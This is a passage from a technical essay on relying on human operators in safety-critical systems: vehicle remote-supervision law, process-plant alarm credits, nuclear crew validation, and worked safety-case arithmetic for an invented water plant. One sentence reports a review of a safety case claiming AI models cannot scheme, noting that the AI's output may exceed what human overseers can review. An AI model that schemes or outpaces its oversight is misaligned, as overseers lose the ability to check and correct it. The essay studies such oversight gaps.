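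Most of this is not yet in force. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) expects the full regime from late 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available under rules that took effect on 15 May 2026. Pilot companies must maintain a safety case that covers their remote supervision arrangements, according to Burges Salmon's *The new GB Self-Driving Pilot Scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot Guidance*. The requirements for those arrangements are less settled, and Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road* describes a government call for evidence on how to regulate remote assistance and remote driving. The general benchmark is clearer, as CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains that the vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

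Under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which many countries apply to Level 3 cars, a car that has asked the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop. The regulation does not require proof that the driver will respond within that time, because the car must stop itself if the driver does not respond.

A 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch off its automated driving, but need not watch it continuously. The implementing regulation of 2022 required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in a minimal risk condition. Like the similar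 assurances companies gave Markey, this protects people only if the vehicle detects the danger. Since December 2025, a separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period.

**California.** The state adopted much more specific rules on 28 April 2026, some of which it is phasing in. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they set licensing qualifications for remote drivers and assistants, along with permitting and training requirements. Companies must also:

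- test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy them commercially (500,000 miles each for heavy vehicles);
- prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations;
- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds;
- direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

The 30-second limit addresses Waymo's slow replies to the city during the San Francisco blackout. But it applies to calls from police and firefighters, not to requests from the cars, and it doesn't require the replies to be accurate.

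At the US federal level, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill in March that would set standards for where remote assistants work, the delay between them and the vehicles, their qualifications, and reporting. The list does not mention operator error, although the reporting requirements could cover it. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. A requirement to measure their errors would show how valuable that backup is, while a ban would remove it.

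### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, puts a number on the driver. Engineers rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. For a malfunction that could kill someone in an everyday situation, such as unwanted steering at speed, controllability has this effect:

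| Controllability class | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

There is also a class C0, controllable in general, for which the standard assigns no integrity level.

This reasoning follows the accident formula in the opening section. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. At level C, it is fewer than one per 10 million hours. If drivers fail to control 10% of the failures allowed at level C, the accident rate is still one per 100 million hours. If they fail to control half, the rate is five times as high, and the designers have chosen the wrong level.

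The standard's guidance accepts a fairly small test as support for a C2 rating. If 20 out of 20 drivers pass, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 85% of all drivers would. The definition of C2 sets the threshold at 90%, which would take 29 drivers without a failure. Supporting C1 the same way would take 299 drivers. The guidance acknowledges that such a test might not be feasible, so engineers have to rely more on judgement for C1, the class in which they trust the driver most.

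The ratings also assume a driver who is licensed, fit to drive and obeying the law. That assumption is reasonable for someone driving by hand, but poor for someone who has supervised a Level 2 car for an hour. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers software that works as designed but misclassifies a pedestrian, as well as foreseeable misuse.

### Alarms in process plants

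IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for automatic safety systems, limits how much a company may rely on the operator. A company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system, including an operator's response to its alarms. The operator's failure probability in the calculation therefore cannot be below 0.1, which is why that number appears so often.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection, and the company will accept one overflow every 10,000 years. The company must then reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. An operator responding to an ordinary alarm can contribute a factor of 10, so independent equipment must provide the remaining factor of 100.

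EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarms, allows a failure probability below 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm only if the company designs the alarm to the same standards as an automatic safety system. Even then, it advises against claiming a probability below 0.01 for any operator action, however simple. Guidance on layer of protection analysis sets conditions for using even 0.1. The signal must be clear, the action simple and documented, and the operator must have enough time, often at least ten minutes. The alarm must also not depend on whatever caused the problem. If a stuck level sensor makes the controller overfill a tank, an alarm from the same sensor does not count as protection.

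This cap limits how reliable analysts can assume an operator is, without requiring anyone to test the operator. It offers less protection when analysts treat it as an estimate of how often operators actually fail. In a difficult emergency, operators may fail far more than 10% of the time, as participants in Amazu and colleagues' formaldehyde experiment did during the alarm flood.

### Nuclear control rooms

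The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most demanding process. Its staff review the human side of a plant's design using NUREG-0711, whose 2012 revision covers twelve elements, from past operating experience to monitoring people's performance once the plant is running. They check that the designers have identified the human actions that matter most for safety and shown that the displays, procedures, staffing and training support them.

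Integrated system validation comes near the end. Complete crews work through normal operations and emergencies in a realistic simulator, including failures of the displays and automation. The crew members should resemble the plant's future operators and must not have helped to design it. The designers have to set the pass criteria in advance. If a crew fails one, the designers must find the cause, correct it and test again.

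As in other simulator studies, success by a few crews is not enough to show that the probability of failure is low. The test is most useful for finding designs that do not work, such as a display that leads several crews to the same wrong diagnosis.

The NRC has also long required evidence about individual operators. To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. These requirements are close to what Bainbridge recommended for skills that fade. No comparable rule applies to the owner of a Level 2 car.

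### Which rules would catch a poor operator

One way to compare these requirements is to ask whether a system could still be approved under each if its operators failed half the times they were needed.

| Rule | What the company shows about the operator | Could these operators pass? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Able to understand, override and stop the system | Yes |
| German technical supervisor | Qualifications and licence | Yes, but the vehicle must refuse dangerous orders |
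| California remote staff | Qualifications and training | Yes, unless the safety case measures their errors |
| IEC 61511 | Conditions for a credit of at most a factor of ten | Yes, with accidents up to five times the estimate |
| ISO 26262, test for class C2 | 20 out of 20 drivers avoid harm | About one chance in a million |
| NUREG-0711 | Crews succeed in simulated emergencies | 1.6% chance, if six crews each attempt one emergency |

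The two tests are much less likely to detect moderate problems. Six crews who each fail 10% of the time have a 53% chance of all passing. Participants in a test are also likely to be more alert than usual.

Weak requirements for the operator are reasonable if the machine stays safe when the operator fails, as the German law and the UN regulation are meant to ensure. A regulator then needs proof that the machine can stay safe without the operator. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped and waited, but some did so in front of emergency vehicles. Article 14 is harder to defend this way, because it requires a means of stopping the system safely but does not require the system to be safe if nobody stops it.

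### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where a misleading panel light contributed to the operators' mistake.

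An oversight law can make misplaced blame worse, because a company that has provided a stop button and a warning about automation bias can argue that the operator should have pressed the button. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) makes a similar case about Level 2 cars, whose drivers remain responsible without the training, information and control they would need to supervise well. It cites research on people's readiness to blame these drivers even when the drivers had little chance of preventing the crash. A company that can blame a careless operator also has less reason to fix the conditions that made carelessness likely.

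After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. This only partly fits Elish's description because, although Uber had removed safeguards, an attentive operator would have had time to prevent the collision. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, whom Boeing had not told about MCAS, had far less control over the outcome.

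There is a good case for keeping somebody personally responsible. Someone needs clear authority to stop a machine, and that person may hesitate if the duty belongs to a whole department. Victims deserve an answer from someone who can explain the decision, and a large company may treat a fine as an ordinary expense. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a philosophical account of meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which requires a system's outcomes to be traceable to at least one human in its design, deployment or operation.

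That human can be a manager rather than the operator, since a manager can choose how many cars share the queue and a remote assistant cannot. The British Act partly follows this idea. It makes companies nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information they give the regulator and who can be prosecuted if it is false. In California, police can send a notice of a traffic violation to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The company would then be the first to deal with a wrong answer like the one in Austin.

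Operators can keep some liability under such an arrangement. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl for a legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car gave adequate alerts and information. A driver who ignored a clear warning would be liable, but might not be if the car failed without warning. Courts would still have to decide which alerts and information were adequate, and evidence of how ordinary drivers respond to the same alert would help.

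Investigators also need operators to speak frankly, but fear of prosecution discourages them from doing so. According to a document on Parallel Parliament (2025), the British government plans no-blame investigations of automated-vehicle incidents, like those for aviation and rail. Such investigations can run alongside a separate process for deciding liability.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises a proposal by Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, to replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. Before deploying a system, an organisation would have to justify and evaluate it, then submit it to democratic review. For a control room or a robotaxi fleet, the organisation would have to produce evidence that its operators can do the job before anyone could be blamed for failing at it.

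## Using an operator model in a safety case for infrastructure

An organisation can use a safety case to present evidence that its operators can do the job. A safety case consists of claims, an argument and evidence, and its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how the argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with concrete evidence, such as test results.

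In an invented example, a water plant's operator works in a distant control room. About twice a year, the dosing controller starts adding too much chlorine, and the operator has 15 minutes to stop the dosing pump before the water reaches customers. If the operator fails, an automatic trip should close the outlet valve, but the trip fails 1 time in 100. The hazardous event is overdosed water reaching customers, and the company will accept one such event per 1,000 years.

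| Part of the safety case | At the water plant |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Overdosed water reaches customers less than once per 1,000 years |
| Argument | Overdosing is rare, the operator usually stops it, and the trip catches most of the rest |
| Evidence | Dosing records, operator drills, trip tests |

An operator model can help engineers find hazards, estimate how often they lead to harm, compare designs and decide how many operators to employ. Its assumptions also determine what the company needs to check once the plant is running.

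The top claim has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends that the claim name the system's version, its operating conditions and who has authority over what. For the water plant, the claim should also state how many plants each operator supervises, because the evidence may not hold if that number doubles.

A safety case can fail if it leaves the operator's work vague, because nobody can estimate an error probability for a task it does not describe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a published argument that certain AI models cannot scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do, and that AI systems may produce more output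 than people can realistically review.

### Finding hazards with STPA

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that could happen even if no component breaks. They define the losses and hazards, draw who controls what, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could occur.

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas treats the operator as a controller with a mental model, a set of beliefs about the process. These beliefs can be wrong, for instance because a sensor has failed or information arrives late. The diagram of who controls what does not imply that anyone will send the right command or obey it.

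A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists. For the action "stop the dosing pump", they might be:

| Problem with the action | Result at the water plant | Operator's mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not take it | The pump keeps overdosing | The high reading comes from a faulty sensor |
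| The operator takes it when it is harmful | Undisinfected water leaves the plant | A false high reading is real |
| The operator takes it too late | Overdosed water has already left | There is still time, because the screen shows old data |
| The operator ends it too soon | The pump starts overdosing again | A colleague has repaired the controller |

The company's claim leaves out the hazard in the second row. The trip responds only to high chlorine, so it would not stop undisinfected water. An operator who stops the pump at every high reading would do well in overdosing drills but make undisinfected water more likely.

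*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that analysts also look for causes other than the operator's own thinking, such as missing feedback or errors in written procedures. A clearer screen would help with the third row, but not if the procedure tells the operator to wait.

Plant operators can help check the list of unsafe control actions. For the experimental plant in Ancona, Simone and colleagues identified 90 that were theoretically possible, and 65 remained after they reviewed the list with the plant's operators. Such a review saves work, but operators may dismiss an action as unrealistic just because they have never seen it happen.

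STPA does not produce probabilities, and some of its supporters consider that an advantage. In *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thornberry (2014) argues that calling poor performance "human error" explains little about accidents and does not do enough to improve safety. That is a good reason to look for causes before estimating rates, but the water company still has to decide whether one trip is enough, and it cannot do so from a list of causes.

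*A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) connects STPA to human reliability analysis. In its example, an operator receives many alarms during a suspected cyberattack, and security alerts look the same as ordinary ones. High workload makes the operator more likely to misread an alert, which delays the response, so the analysts derive a requirement that security alerts look different. The framework ranks conditions as better or worse without estimating error probabilities, and Thron and colleagues have not yet tested it in a working plant.

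### Estimating the rate of hazardous events

For the water plant, the accident formula becomes

**hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of operator error × probability that the trip fails**

With an operator error probability of 0.01, this gives 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0002 events a year. That is one event every 5,000 years on average, a fifth of the maximum rate of 0.001 a year set by the target.

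An analyst could get roughly 0.01 from SPAR-H by rating every condition as normal, but that is optimistic. 0.01 is the lowest figure that EEMUA 191 recommends claiming, and HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system. At 0.1, the plant would have 0.002 hazardous events a year and miss its target.

Practitioners disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to operators. According to AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some credit none, while others assume more than a tenfold reduction. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* does not say what reliability to assign to the operator.

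The figure also has to cover the equipment the operator depends on. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* applies the limit for claiming more than a tenfold risk reduction to the whole safety function, including the operator's action. If the alarm and the remote pump switch together fail 2% of the time and the operator errs 1% of the time, the whole function fails about 3% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of demands come during alarm floods, when the operator errs half the time. Setting the equipment failures aside, the mean error probability is

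**0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059**

The estimate rises to 2 × 0.059 × 0.01, or 0.00118 a year, and the plant fails to meet its target. Floods account for about 85% of the operator's expected errors, which helps engineers to choose between improvements:

| Change | Mean operator error | Hazardous events per year | Meets target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | 0.00118 | No |
| Training cuts error outside floods to 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.00102 | No |
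| Prioritised alarms cut error in floods to 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.00078 | Yes |
| A better trip fails half as often | 0.059 | 0.00059 | Yes |

Training that makes the operator ten times as reliable on ordinary days is not enough. The assumed benefit of prioritised alarms is proportionally about as large as the benefit Amazu and colleagues estimated in their formaldehyde experiment.

The same model can inform staffing. Suppose the operator also supervises a second plant, and handling a flood takes ten minutes. If both plants need help at once, the operator finishes with the one handled second after 20 minutes, five minutes too late. If this happens in half of all floods, and each plant is equally likely to be handled first, the operator finishes too late at the original plant in a quarter of its floods. Without the improvements in the table, the error probability in floods at that plant rises to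 0.625 and its hazardous events to 0.00143 a year. The operator's average workload could still look light, since the plants have so few demands. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* therefore assesses staffing against hazardous incidents, which it treats as the worst case.

### When the operator and the backup fail together

These calculations assume that the trip is no more likely to fail when the operator fails. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption. For example, if one chlorine sensor feeds both the alarm and the trip and sticks at a normal reading, the operator sees nothing wrong and the trip does not act.

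Let c be the share of demands on which such a cause disables both safeguards. Then, approximately,

**hazardous events per year = demands per year × (c + operator error × trip failure)**

If c is one in 1,000, even the favourable estimate, with an operator error of 0.01, rises from 0.0002 to 0.0022 a year, more than twice the target. To meet the target, c would have to be below one in 2,500. With only two demands a year, centuries of operation could be too little to show whether c is that low.

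A shared cause can also make both failures more likely without guaranteeing either. Suppose a power problem sets off the alarm floods and also affects the trip, so that nine out of ten trip failures occur during floods. The trip still fails 1 time in 100 overall, but it now fails in 9% of floods. The operator fails in half of the floods, so the plant has about 0.009 hazardous events a year, more than seven times the estimate from the two average failure probabilities.

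Designers can overlook shared causes of failure even when they search for them. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. If a water plant's trip and its link to the control room both depended on GPS, one jammer could disable both.

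Separate sensors, power supplies and communication links reduce the risk. HSE also recommends different technologies, because two identical devices can contain the same fault. The people need to be independent too. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* requires, among other conditions for crediting an operator's response, that the person responding did not cause the problem.

Testing the operator and the trip separately cannot show that they fail at different times. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) presents a calculation for software components that does not assume independence. If two components back each other up, the worst case consistent with the tests is that they always fail together. An assessor can then add the numbers of tests together but cannot multiply the failure probabilities.

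At the water plant, 300 successful drills and 300 successful trip tests would each support a failure probability below 0.01. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.0001 for a joint failure, whereas the worst-case calculation gives 0.005, or 0.01 hazardous events a year. The worst-case figure is probably far too pessimistic for a person and a valve. The company could narrow the gap between the two estimates by testing both safeguards together, for example by cutting the power in a drill and recording whether the operator and the trip each respond.

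### How many successful demands are enough

If the operator errs with probability p, the chance of N demands in a row without an error is (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the error probability is below p, a company needs enough demands to make that chance 5% or less, which works out at about

**N = 3 ÷ p**

Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the results for systems that act on demand. The last column converts them using the water plant's rate of two demands a year.

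| Claimed error probability | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Years at one plant, for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 30 | 46 | 15 |
| Below 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 150 |
| Below 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,500 |

A single failure raises the 3,000 to about 4,700. But the water company does not need such a strong claim. With a trip that fails 1 time in 100, it meets its target if the operator's mean error probability is below 0.05. Showing this takes 59 demands without an error, which is still 30 years of operation, and good operators could easily fail the test. If their true error probability were 0.02, they would have only a 30% chance of passing.

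A company might retrain its operators after a failure and restart their test. If it can do this as often as it likes and the retraining achieves nothing, even poor operators will eventually pass by luck. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the software equivalent, fixing the fault and restarting the test, can seem conservative.

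Pooling data from many plants is quicker, since fifty similar plants would produce 100 demands a year. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes and differences in the conditions to which it applies. For example, data from fifty plants in areas with calm weather would be of little use to the company in assessing a plant that floods every winter.

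The formula also depends on conditions that machines satisfy more easily than people. Bishop and Povyakalo describe how testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station to support a failure probability of 0.001 with 99% confidence. Such a system resets after each reactor trip, so every test can start from the same state. An operator remembers the last drill, may expect the next one and gets tired. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the mix of inputs in the tests must be identical, not merely similar, to the mix in future use.

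Simulation helps most with rare conditions. The water plant has a demand during a flood only once every five years, but a simulator can produce 100 such demands in a few weeks. If operators with prioritised alarms failed in 30 of them, the company could be 95% confident that their error probability in floods was below about 38%. Combined with an error probability of 0.01 outside floods, this bound gives at most 0.00095 hazardous events a year, just within the target. This estimate holds only if the simulator passes the validity tests described earlier. Formal verification can complement simulation by proving that the trip's software closes the valve whenever the sensor reads high, but it cannot estimate the operator's error rate.

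Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of demands needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief.

Suppose drills and design reviews make the water company's assessor 80% confident that the operator's error probability is at most 0.01. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that it is exactly 0.01 and a 20% chance that it is just over 0.05. After n demands without a failure,

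**odds that the error probability is at most 0.05 = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.99 ÷ 0.95)^n**

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 38 demands instead of 59. An assessor who started at 50% would need 72. Good prior evidence therefore reduces the testing needed, but the company has to justify starting at 80%, and an overconfident assessor would stop testing too soon.

### Checking the assumptions in service

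A safety case written before a plant opens can later become wrong even if nobody edits it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) distinguishes static assurance, developed before a system enters service, from dynamic assurance, which concerns whether the system still meets its safety requirements during operation. The paper uses inspection robots as its example and cites research finding that companies update safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors.

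In-service records can quickly disprove some assumptions, although confirming that an operator rarely errs takes longer. The water plant's safety case assumes that 10% of demands occur during floods, and with prioritised alarms the plant meets its target only if that share is below about 14%. If three of the first four demands came during floods, the company would have good reason to reopen the case after only two years, because the chance of this would be about 0.4% if the true share were 10%.

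Routine operation supplies more data. HSE recommends monitoring how fast alarms arrive, how long operators take to accept and respond to them, how heavy the workload is and how many alarms are a nuisance. Operators may handle thousands of routine alarms between emergencies, so slower responses would show up within weeks. They would justify a drill, although they would not prove that the operators would fail in an emergency.

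A fall in the number of interventions is harder to interpret. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that extrapolating the trend in takeovers by human drivers is not a suitable basis for claims about the safety of self-driving cars. Operators at the water plant might intervene less because the dosing controller has improved or because they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

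Software may be able to detect when people use a system differently from what its designers assumed. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) studies automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. The user has to announce each meal, and the system may deliver too little insulin if they forget. The researchers converted glucose and insulin readings into images and trained software to recognise the pattern of an unannounced meal.

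The study had 1,555 images of such meals, but they came from only 55 snacks eaten by five people. Images from the same snack are not independent evidence, so this is a small test of the idea. A water company could look for similar departures more simply, for instance by recording when operators mute alarms or supervise more plants than the safety case allows.

When the company deliberately changes something, such as the operators' display, it has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian method for combining evidence from before and after a change, which reduces the new testing needed. A new font would not justify discarding ten years of records, but a redesigned alarm system could make most records of operator performance irrelevant. The trip's test results would remain valid if the redesign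 did not change the trip.

### AI assistance in writing the safety case

Engineers increasingly use language models to draft hazard analyses. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading an AI's draft first can make engineers worse at finding the hazards it omits, for four reasons:

- The draft influences what they think of as a hazard.
- They spend most of their time checking what is in the draft.
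- They doubt their own findings if the AI did not list them.
- Managers see a fast draft and shorten the schedule.

Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects leave the engineer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of their ability, and multiplying these gives about 10%. The engineer therefore finds under 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, instead of 85%.

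| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer analyses, AI handles formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer analyses first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique acknowledges that these percentages are illustrations, not measurements. The comparison is also uneven, because one row has three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, slightly worse than the engineer alone. The paper states that reviewing a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the formula puts that threshold at 84%.

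That threshold also undermines the paper's claim that the outcome depends entirely on how engineers use the AI, not on how capable it is. An AI that found 95% of the hazards would make even the review arrangement better than an engineer alone. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA, but today's models are far more capable.

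The advice to analyse hazards before consulting the AI is still sensible, because following it takes little extra effort and a hazard missing from the list is hard to notice. At the water plant, an AI draft that covered only missed alarms might lead engineers to overlook the risk that an operator stops the pump needlessly. Siddique also recommends that assessors ask how a company produced its analysis, since a careful hazard table and a hastily approved AI draft can look identical.

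### Doing without a timely human response

The water company could avoid most of these uncertainties by designing the plant to be safe even if the operator never responds in time. HSE recommended something similar after a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the blast. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE's conclusion that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm".

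US nuclear regulation now has a category for such designs. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires these plants to meet safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of the events considered. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones (Perkins Coie, *NRC finalizes new risk informed technology inclusive regulatory framework*).

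Without credit for the operator, the water plant's automatic protection must fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. Two independent trips that each fail 1 time in 100 would meet this limit comfortably, with 0.0002 hazardous events a year. But if 5% of each trip's failures came from a shared cause, the rate would be about 0.00118 a year, the same as with one trip and the operator who struggles in alarm floods. To meet the limit, the shared part has to stay below about 4%. Engineers can test valves and sensors for shared failures far more often than they can test a person in a real emergency, which is a strong reason to prefer a second trip to relying on the operator.

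A safety case that leaves the operator out of its calculation still depends on people, because a technician who miscalibrates both chlorine sensors can disable both trips. Adding trips also increases the number of false ones, which can close the outlet and leave a hospital or a fire crew without water. The company has reason to keep a trained operator, even if its safety case gives that operator no credit, because the best automatic response may be unclear in a situation that nobody foresaw.

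A physical change may help more than a second trip or a better alarm. If a tank between the plant and its customers held a day's supply of treated water, the trip could close the outlet without cutting anyone off. The operator would then have a day, instead of 15 minutes, to find the fault.
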